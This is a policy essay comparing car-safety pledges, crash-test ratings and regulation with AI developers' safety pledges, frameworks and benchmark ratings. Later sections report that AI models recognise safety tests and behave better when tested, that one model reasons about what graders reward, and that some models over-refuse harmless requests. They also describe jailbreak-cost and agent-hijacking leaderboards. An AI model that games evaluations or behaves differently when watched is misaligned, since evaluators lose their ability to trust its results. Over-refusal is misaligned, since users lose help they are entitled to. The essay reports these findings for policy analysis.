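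## Joint pledges by companies

A company that adds a safeguard on its own bears a cost that its competitors avoid. If every carmaker adds the same $50 feature within the same few years, none loses buyers to a cheaper rival because of it. A joint pledge can achieve this without a law if enough companies sign and keep it. US carmakers did so with automatic emergency braking. AI developers have made several pledges since 2023, with weaker results.

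### The automatic braking pledge

In September 2015 IIHS and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, challenged carmakers to make automatic braking standard. Ten companies agreed that month. By March 2016, 20 had agreed, and together they sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States. At the time, automatic braking was standard on only 17 of the 194 most popular models and optional on another 71, as Lowy reported in *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016).

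Under the terms in IIHS (2016), the companies would put automatic braking on virtually all vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded by September 1, 2022, and on those between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups, three years later. "Virtually all" meant at least 95% of the vehicles a company built in the year starting on that date. Cars with manual gearboxes got two extra years.

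The system had to warn the driver in time and, in IIHS braking tests at 12 mph and 25 mph, cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one test or at least 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting the target would therefore meet the braking requirement.

Every year each company reported what share of its vehicles had a qualifying system, and IIHS published the figures for each company by name. Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, helped monitor progress.

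### How the slowest carmakers caught up

Four companies had reached 95% by 2019, 10 by 2020, 12 by 2021, 15 by 2022 and all 20 by 2023. The table shows the slowest companies, with Ford and Honda for comparison. It combines figures from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each year ends on August 31.

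| Share of light vehicles with automatic braking | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | 86% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Ford | 65% | 91% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Kia | 59% | 75% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| Porsche | 38% | 55% | 59% | 70% | 96% |
| Maserati | 69% | 48% | 72% | 71% | 96% |
| General Motors | 29% | 47% | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Mitsubishi | 5% | 39% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
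| Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler until 2021) | 10% | 14% | 43% | 96% | 96%* |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% | 99% |

*Carried over from the year before.

In December 2020 IIHS named the five companies that had equipped fewer than half of their vehicles. Consumer Reports singled out Fiat Chrysler and demanded a plan for catching up. Two years later the company, by then part of Stellantis, had raised the share of its vehicles that were equipped from 14% to 96%. Ford's share had risen even faster, from 6% in 2018 to 91% in 2020.

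The figures have some gaps. They show zeros for Jaguar Land Rover, although Consumer Reports found automatic braking standard on all of its 2021 models, because the company hadn't confirmed that those models met the pledge's requirements. Companies could also stop reporting once they reached 95%. We know that Honda fell to 93% in 2022, because of supply problems, only because it kept reporting. BMW and Tesla filed nothing that year, so a similar drop at either company would have gone unnoticed.

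The pledge had no separate target for heavier vehicles, so a company could leave most of its large pickups and vans without automatic braking if it equipped enough of its smaller cars. In 2023 General Motors met the target for its whole production although only 6% of its heavier vehicles had the feature. Stellantis was the last company to finish, with 100% of its heavier vehicles equipped in the year to August 2026, according to IIHS. Two General Motors vans, the Chevrolet Express 2500 and the GMC Savana 2500, still had no automatic braking when IIHS (2026) tested commercial vehicles that October.

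### Effects on crashes

Carmakers and NHTSA pool their data in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Its researchers matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. They compared how often cars with and without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead, relative to how often they had crashes that the feature couldn't have affected. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports that automatic braking cut these rear-end crashes by 49.1%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%.

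The systems also improved. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), which describes an earlier analysis of the same vehicles, reports a reduction of 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian detection, which the pledge didn't require, had a much smaller effect. PARTS found that it cut crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars by 8.5%, while IIHS had found a 27% reduction for pedestrians alone.

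These results measure the effect of the braking systems, not of the pledge. Most of the standard systems on sale in 2022 earned IIHS's top rating, well above the pledge's minimum, so a system that only met the minimum might not halve crashes. Some companies would have added automatic braking without the pledge. Around the time it was made, Toyota was planning to have automatic braking on 25 of its 30 models by 2017, and Volvo on all of its models by 2018. IIHS forecast that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, but these figures aren't measured results.

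The timing is the best evidence that the pledge mattered. The share of General Motors vehicles with automatic braking rose from 73% to 98% in the last year before the deadline, and Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover made similar jumps. IIHS had been rating automatic braking since 2013, so ratings alone don't easily explain why all four companies made these jumps just before the deadline.

### Did the pledge delay a better rule?

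In January 2016, two months before the pledge, safety advocates asked NHTSA to require automatic braking. When the pledge appeared, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) and its allies accused the agency of negotiating it behind closed doors to avoid a rule. They pointed out that Honda already sold cars that could stop from 40 mph without hitting a stationary vehicle, while the pledge accepted cars that couldn't do so from 12 mph. They also objected that nobody could enforce the pledge. A carmaker would have to recall cars that failed a legal standard, but it faced no penalty for breaking the pledge.

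NHTSA turned the request down in January 2017. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), it argued that the pledge and safety ratings together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule. It also argued that a rule would make automatic braking standard up to three years later than the pledge would, or possibly more. NHTSA wanted to work on other rules first, including one, which it later abandoned, on cars that warn each other by radio.

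The critics were right that the pledge helped to put off a rule, since NHTSA cited it as a reason for refusing to make one. They were also right that its standard was weak. The agency's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, states that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge didn't cover. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had automatic braking, but only about 65% of that year's models met the tougher tests in the government's rating program.

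Defenders of the pledge reply that it put automatic braking on cars years before any law could. All 20 companies had met the light-vehicle target by August 2023, while the rule takes effect in September 2029 at the earliest. The gap is six years partly because the rule started late. Congress ordered it in November 2021, just under eight years before the 2029 deadline. At the same pace, a rule begun in January 2016 would have taken effect in late 2023, only months after the pledge's deadline. Adding the two-year delay that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 would move that date to late 2025, which the agency in 2016 thought was the earliest realistic date.

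The pledge therefore probably saved up to about two years compared with a prompt rule. A rule written in 2016 would have been weaker than the 2024 rule, because the technology was less mature, but it could still have required more than the pledge did. NHTSA's mistake was to treat the pledge as a reason to wait, when it could have accepted the pledge and begun work on a rule at the same time.

### Why carmakers kept their word

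The braking pledge covered a single feature that anyone could check on a test track. It had a numerical target and a deadline, and yearly figures showed which companies were behind. Almost every carmaker had signed, so companies had little reason to fear that a competitor would save money by staying out.

The pledge was also fairly easy to keep. The technology already existed, IIHS rewarded it in its ratings, and it protected the people who paid for it. Carmakers might not have kept a similar pledge on softer hoods, which protect pedestrians rather than the car's buyer.

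The main AI pledges lack most of these strengths.

| | Braking pledge (2016) | White House (2023) | Seoul (2024) | China (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies promised | One feature | Eight broad commitments | To publish a safety framework and follow it | Broad commitments on testing, security and openness |
| Measurable target | 95% of vehicles, with a braking test | None | A published framework, with limits the company chooses | None |
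| Deadline | 2022 and 2025 | None | February 2025 for the framework | None |
| Organizers named the laggards | Yes | No | No | No |
| Members | 20 companies with over 99% of US sales | 16, none of them Chinese | 20 from several countries, without DeepSeek or Alibaba | 17 Chinese companies |

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four covered marking AI-generated content, reporting what models can do, studying risks to society and using AI for problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

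The original White House commitments largely left out fast followers because they applied only to models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4. A company whose new model only matched GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. For the companies that joined in September, the White House extended the commitments to models more powerful than each company's own best. The promise to protect model weights covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so companies could still publish theirs.

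In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the 16 companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insiders who might steal its weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

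The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

| When companies signed | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 42.5% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

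The early signatories had a little more time, but the first two groups both had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That group included the leading developers, which were already doing some of what they promised. The scores therefore don't show that the pledge spread safeguards from pioneers to followers. Testing that would require scores from before the companies signed.

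The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company may protect its weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies with no image or audio models got these points automatically.

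The promises were also vague, which made them easy to meet technically. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He noted that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, and that a program like this still arguably met the commitment. The braking pledge was also weak, but there was little room to dispute whether a car had passed its test.

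Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and some companies have done more since. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of its best models. The gap between companies remains wide. First-round signatories took the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades, but Meta, which signed on the same day, was well behind. Those grades cover different questions, so we can't tell from them whether the average of 52% has risen.

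### The Seoul and Chinese pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework setting out which risks from its models would be intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if a model came close to posing one. If a company couldn't keep the risks below its own limits, it would not develop or release the model. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

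The Seoul pledge had a deadline and included followers that the White House pledge did not cover, such as Mistral, xAI and Z.ai. But each company chose its own limits, as if each carmaker in the braking pledge had designed its own braking test.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments. But in December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments organized by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious dangers, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. These commitments resemble the White House ones and share their main weakness, which is that they set no limit at which a company must stop.

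The pledge does not seem to have made publishing safety results routine. Z.ai signed both pledges but reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, and Concordia's tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro came almost two years after DeepSeek signed. SemiAnalysis also counted few published results, although its count includes models released before the pledge.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. These frameworks are a series of if-then promises. If tests show that a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

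By the end of 2025, METR listed 12 companies with such a framework: the three pioneers plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Several, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs in February 2025, just as the Seoul deadline arrived. As with the carmakers, the timing suggests that the deadline had an effect.

All 12 had signed the Seoul pledge, so 60% of its signatories had kept the simplest part, compared with 100% for the braking pledge. METR's list did not include Mistral or any of the three Chinese signatories, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. It also did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which had not signed. Since then, laws in California and the European Union have begun to require frameworks from the largest developers.

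Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own. Followers usually take much less time to match a pioneer's models. A framework costs far less to produce than a frontier model, so cost can't explain the delay.

Some of the later frameworks were weaker. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but left out the danger of models acting on their own, which all three pioneers had included. Its limit also applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model didn't reach the limit if another company's model already offered the same help. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is freely available. But a fast follower almost always releases its model after someone else's, so such a limit will rarely stop it.

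xAI's first version, a draft from February 2025, applied only to future models that it hadn't begun to develop. The company missed its own deadline for a final version, which it published that August. One of the conditions for releasing a model was that it should lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. A model could meet that condition and still lie very often.

Pioneers have also been accused of breaking their promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its first safety information about the model only weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google said it was honoring its commitments. Pioneers have also loosened their safety frameworks, so followers now have weaker examples to copy.

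Resistance to agent hijacking would be a good subject for an AI pledge modeled on the braking one. Developers could promise that, by a certain date, their agents would follow planted instructions in fewer than 1% of test attempts. An outside body would run the test and publish every company's result. It would have to keep writing new attacks, since developers could train their models to resist a fixed set. Open-weight developers could sign as well, because much of this resistance is in the model itself. A pledge to refuse help with hacking would be much harder to agree on, because developers that publish their weights can't promise that a refusal will last.

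## Safety ratings and published comparisons

Unlike a pledge, which covers only the companies that sign it, a safety rating can cover any product on the market, even if its maker doesn't want to take part. It can also reward a company for doing better than a pledge or a law requires. Ratings have changed cars a great deal, but AI ratings are much newer, and there is little public evidence that they have led developers to change a model.

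### From crash test to redesign

IIHS's small overlap test, introduced in 2012, shows how a car rating works. Engineers send a car at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that covers a quarter of its front width, as if one corner had hit a tree. They measure how far the structure pushes into the cabin, use a dummy in the driver's seat to estimate a driver's injuries, and check how well the belt and airbags held the dummy. From this they grade the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS publishes the grade and gives its Top Safety Pick awards to cars that do well across its tests. Carmakers advertise the awards, so a company with a poor grade has a reason to redesign its car.

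IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that at first only about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good grade, and 40% were rated poor. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good grade. By 2023, almost every vehicle tested earned one.

Carmakers had responded more slowly to the first IIHS frontal test, introduced in 1995, with the share of good grades rising by about 2 points a year instead of 6. Matt Moore of HLDI attributes the faster response to the later test to the growing value of ratings as a marketing tool, IIHS reported in 2019. The comparison is rough because, if the average for the older test covers all 23 years to 2018, it couldn't have exceeded 4.3 points a year even if the share had risen from zero to 100%.

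### Ratings and deaths in real crashes

Crash-test grades are useful only if they predict what happens on the road. In a 2023 study, IIHS compared driver deaths per frontal crash across grades, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for differences between drivers. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, so moving from acceptable to good made little difference.

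The effect is probably larger in small overlap crashes, the kind the test imitates. US crash records don't identify these crashes, so the researchers had to count all frontal ones. Earlier IIHS research had found that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good grades in the older test. If the redesigns helped only in that quarter, a 12% reduction overall would mean one of about 48% there (0.12 / 0.25).

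Studies of other tests found bigger differences. IIHS has reported that, compared with a poor grade, a good grade in its 1995 frontal test is associated with a 46% lower risk of death in a frontal crash, and a good grade in its side test with a 70% lower risk in a driver's-side crash. In Sweden, Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) found that people in cars with five stars from Euro NCAP were 68% less likely (±32 percentage points) to die in a crash than people in two-star cars. Cars with high grades tend to be newer and better equipped, so the tested features may not explain the whole difference.

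### Chinese cars in European tests

Chinese carmakers in Europe are the car industry's closest parallel to fast followers in AI. They entered a market led by established companies, offered lower prices and at first did very badly in crash tests.

| Year | Car | Tester | Stars out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Landwind SUV | ADAC | 0 |
| 2007 | Brilliance BS6 | ADAC | 1 |
| 2010 | Landwind CV9 | Euro NCAP | 2 |
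| 2011 | MG6, Geely Emgrand EC7 | Euro NCAP | 4 |
| 2013 | Qoros 3 | Euro NCAP | 5 |
| 2014 | MG3 | Euro NCAP | 3 |
| 2022 | BYD Atto 3, MG4, Ora Funky Cat, Wey Coffee 01 | Euro NCAP | 5 |

ADAC, a German motoring club, used Euro NCAP's method for the first two tests, including a frontal crash at 64 km/h. It concluded that the Landwind's driver would probably have died. Euro NCAP made its tests stricter several times over these years, so five stars were harder to earn in 2022 than in 2013.

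European law explains only part of the improvement. Its frontal test used a speed of 56 km/h, and still did in 2022. A crash at 64 km/h involves about 31% more energy ((64/56)² ≈ 1.31), so a car could meet the law and still do badly in ADAC's test. The law did more for driver assistance, requiring automatic braking on newly approved models from July 2022.

Brilliance's response is the clearest sign that a rating influenced a carmaker. After the BS6 earned one star, the company strengthened the car, which earned three in a later test in Spain. Growing skill also mattered, as Qoros hired engineers from European carmakers and Geely bought Volvo in 2010. China had also started its own rating program in 2006, which gave carmakers a reason to prepare for crash tests at home.

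But a company that can build a safe car doesn't always do so. In December 2023, a year after the MG4 earned five stars in Europe, the Australian rating program ANCAP gave zero stars to MG's cheap petrol sedan, the MG5, in very similar tests. MG sold the MG5 in Australia even though buyers there could also read safety ratings.

Ratings gave Chinese companies a target well above what the law required, and skill let them reach it, though nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Even so, the first five-star Chinese car came eight years after the Landwind, and top scores took about 17 years to become common.

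### Strengthening only the side that is tested

A company can improve its grade without improving the product as much as buyers think. IIHS at first ran the small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side grades. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good grade on the passenger side, while three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

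The Toyota RAV4 would have earned the poor rating. Its structure intruded as much as 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and a door opened, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). In the Nissan Rogue, the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. Engineers could see that these two cars had different structures on each side. The Subaru Forester looked symmetrical but still would have earned only a marginal rating, so inspecting a car was not enough to predict how it would perform.

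IIHS shared some of the responsibility. It had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more models quickly.

The SUVs are also some of the best evidence that ratings change cars. The same company built both sides of each car in the same year, and the main difference was that IIHS tested only one side. The researchers ran IIHS's older frontal test on the passenger's side of two of the cars, including the RAV4, and found little difference from the driver's side. IIHS says this is because countries where drivers sit on the right run similar tests on that side. No other organization ran the small overlap test.

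IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). Redesigns take years, so carmakers had probably begun to respond before those ratings existed. From the 2018 model year, a car also needed a good or acceptable passenger-side grade to win the top award (Jalopnik, *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). By 2023 nearly every vehicle had good grades on both sides.

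IIHS had already found a cheaper solution for its roof-strength test. It chooses which side to test at random, so carmakers have to strengthen both, as Mays reported for Cars.com.

AI developers have more freedom than carmakers to choose their tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a finding that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used on leading models by March 2024. A similar problem affects tests of ability. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's own report. Testers can make such selection harder by keeping their questions secret, as Gray Swan does, which has much the same effect as choosing at random which side of a car's roof to test.

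### Who rates AI

The insurers behind IIHS save money when cars crash less. No AI rating has a backer with such a direct interest in fewer accidents.

| Rating | Who runs it | What it measures | Followers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Company conduct and some test results | Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese companies |
| AI Dashboard | Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | Six kinds of risky model behavior | US, Chinese and French models |
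| HELM Safety and AIR-Bench | Stanford University | Mainly refusals | US, Chinese and French models |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI, a nonprofit | Cost of a reliable jailbreak | xAI only; no open-weight models |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, a security company | Safeguards against misuse, agents' behavior | Many, including open-weight models |
| Chinese safety benchmark | CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry | Safety and security of models | Chinese companies |

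The two nonprofits that run the AI Safety Index and the AI Dashboard depend largely on donors. Gray Swan sells security services to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. IIHS would have trouble defending a similar link with a carmaker, though the link doesn't make Gray Swan's results wrong.

CAICT started its benchmark in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It recruits companies through the industry alliance that organized the Chinese safety pledge. AI Safety in China reports that in November 2025 CAICT published its full results on the security of coding models for the first time.

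The AI Safety Index is the broadest of the six. Volunteer reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute then averages their grades. This lets experts use their judgment, but a company can't work out exactly what would raise its grade, as a carmaker can with a crash test. The index also relies mostly on what companies disclose. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades don't certify how safely a model works in use.

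Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalizes open models. It told Axios that its customers can build their own controls into its models, while closed developers decide in private what is safe for everyone (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The company has a point, because one indicator counts against developers whose released weights let users remove safeguards. Another indicator, on privacy, treats customers' ability to run the models themselves as a point in their favor. But openness can't explain the whole result, since Z.ai also publishes its best model's weights and did better.

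Other ratings can give a very different impression. An index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, based partly on European human rights law, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a B, while the Future of Life Institute gives DeepSeek an F. Both could be right, because the first grades a model's answers and the second a company's conduct, but a buyer who sees only the letter grades learns little.

### What the model tests show

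The Future of Life Institute collected results from several independent benchmarks in May 2026. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench mostly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. An agent test measures how often attacks on AI agents, including hijacking attempts, succeed. A virology test uses expert questions that specialists think a model should refuse.

| Model | HELM Safety (higher is safer) | AIR-Bench (higher is safer) | Agent attacks (lower is safer) | Virology (lower is safer) |
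|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 44.5 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 41.5 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 68.0 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 90.1 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 75.8 | 98.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | – | 99.5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 90.9 | 100.0 |

Followers had caught up on general refusals but not on agent attacks. Alibaba's Qwen had the best HELM Safety score and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the best on AIR-Bench, but every follower with a result on agent attacks did worse than all three pioneers. The split between pioneers and followers was less clear on virology, where Grok did almost as well as Claude and Google's Gemini did about as badly as the Chinese models. A buyer who looked only at HELM Safety would think Qwen was the safest model, although it did almost as badly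 as possible on virology.

The averages also hide problems with the tests. AIR-Bench counts refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. GLM 5.1 may refuse too much, since it had the best result on AIR-Bench but by far the worst on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that also checks whether a model answers harmless questions.

Another part of HELM Safety tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions. Gemini scored 0.00 and Mistral 0.14, both well below the one-third expected from guessing among three answers, probably because they didn't answer in the required format. Gemini's overall average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four results, so it seems to exclude the zero. Excluding Mistral's bias result too would raise its average from 0.67 to about 0.81, level with GLM 5.1, though its AIR-Bench score would still be the lowest.

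Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a new index that tries to deal with excessive refusal by scoring models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. It combines four public tests with a private company's own test of whether models still refuse under common attacks. The index launched on December 1, so it's too early to look for effects.

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a measure that is easier to understand, the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to find one that worked against Grok 4.5 in every area tested, while the estimated cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was over $14,000. An expert attacker might find one for less. FAR.AI also published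 a minimum standard consisting only of defenses some developers already use, so a follower can see what it still has to add.

### Has a rating changed an AI model?

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put companies' reputations at stake. The index's grades have not risen so far. The table compares its scores from December 2025 and July 2026, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
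|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The five followers' average fell from 1.08 to 0.84, while the three pioneers' average barely changed. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the two editions, and a new reviewer joined, so lower scores don't prove that the companies became less careful. Only Meta's score rose. It had published a fuller safety framework and begun paying outsiders to find catastrophic risks, but it had also changed its leadership, which may be a bigger reason for these changes than the index.

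Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and noted that more than half of them had answered its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had reported responses from five of eight companies. In 2026 five of nine responded, and xAI had stopped responding. Answering the survey also doesn't show that a company has changed its models.

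The best-documented repairs followed private reports of specific flaws. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in its ChatGPT agent within one business day of CAISI reporting it. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 also followed a report from researchers. A developer can act on a working attack at once, but it learns much less about what to fix from a D for risk assessment.

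### Models that recognize a test

AI models can often tell when they are being tested, which a car in a crash test cannot do. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing such tests to recognizing them nearly as often as US models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80% on this measure. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and that several models also changed their responses.

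A simple model shows how this can distort a ranking. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real situations, recognizes a share a of tests and always behaves well when it recognizes one. The test will then find misbehavior in only

r × (1 − a)

of cases. If r is 10%, a tester would measure 10% for a model that never recognizes tests, 4% for one that recognizes 60% of them and 2% for one that recognizes 80%. All three are equally dangerous in use, but the last looks five times as safe as the first. Real models may recognize a test without behaving any differently, so the distortion could be smaller.

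Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. Their software detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. US regulators exposed this in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

Models can pay attention to scoring in ordinary tests too. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 referred to the test setup in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. When K3 did so, it often reasoned about what the grader would reward. These runs didn't test safety, but they suggest that K3 had learned to work for a high score.

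The problem is worst for tests of what a model does on its own, such as resisting a shutdown. It matters less for refusals, because a model that refuses a bomb-making request when the request looks like a test will probably also refuse a real criminal who sends the same words.

### Will buyers use the scores?

Evidence that AI buyers act on safety scores is hard to find. Chinese open-weight models made up most of the top ten on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026, a month after the Future of Life Institute gave every Chinese company it rated a D- or lower. OpenRouter's customers may have cared more about price and ability, or they may have added their own safeguards.

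Buyers have more reason to use scores for resisting hijacking than scores for refusing to help with cyberattacks, and some will read a high refusal score as a warning that the model will block their work. Attackers can also use the rankings, whereas criminals gain nothing from knowing which cars protect their drivers badly. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows which of four models is easiest to break, although FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks secret.

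Euro NCAP used car buyers' self-interest to protect other people. In 2009 it replaced its separate pedestrian score, which buyers could ignore, with one overall rating that set a minimum for each area. A carmaker that wanted five stars then had to protect pedestrians too. An AI rating could likewise withhold its top grade from a model that resists hijacking but helps with cyberattacks. This would work only if enough customers wanted top-rated models.

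*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for customers who use AI services with a safety certificate. Foreign developers would have to earn the certificate to compete. This could reach Chinese companies that sell hosted models in the United States, but it would do little about models that people download for free. Arbel also argues that a developer can't reliably fake a top place on a public safety leaderboard. The example of the small SUVs of 2016 suggests that developers could, unless the tests keep changing. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI, which would create demand without relying on individual buyers.

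An AI counterpart to IIHS would also need money and independence. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, Frazier (2023) suggests that AI insurers could pay for it, the largest developers could set up a trust, or Congress could fund it through the Federal Reserve, which would protect it from yearly budget fights. He attributes IIHS's influence to steady funding from insurers and decades of publicly challenging carmakers. He expects an AI body to struggle to hire experts because developers pay them far more.

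The insurers with the most to gain may be those that already cover businesses against cyberattacks. They pay for the damage whichever model an attacker used, so they have a reason to test every model, and they could share the cost as car insurers do for crash tests through IIHS. They would care whether a model refuses to help attackers as well as whether it can be hijacked, because their customers are often the victims.

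## Legal requirements

A carmaker must meet the legal requirements of any country where it wants to keep selling, but it can refuse to join a pledge, and it can ignore a bad rating if the car still sells, as MG did with the MG5 in Australia. Laws have brought safety features to the cheapest models and to the last carmakers to adopt them, and some laws have also set a minimum for how well the features must work.

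### Stability control

Stability control was a luxury feature until October 1997, when a tester for a Swedish magazine overturned a Mercedes-Benz A-Class. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Car Safety*, the company fitted the system to every A-Class from February 1998 and added it free to the 18,000 cars already delivered.

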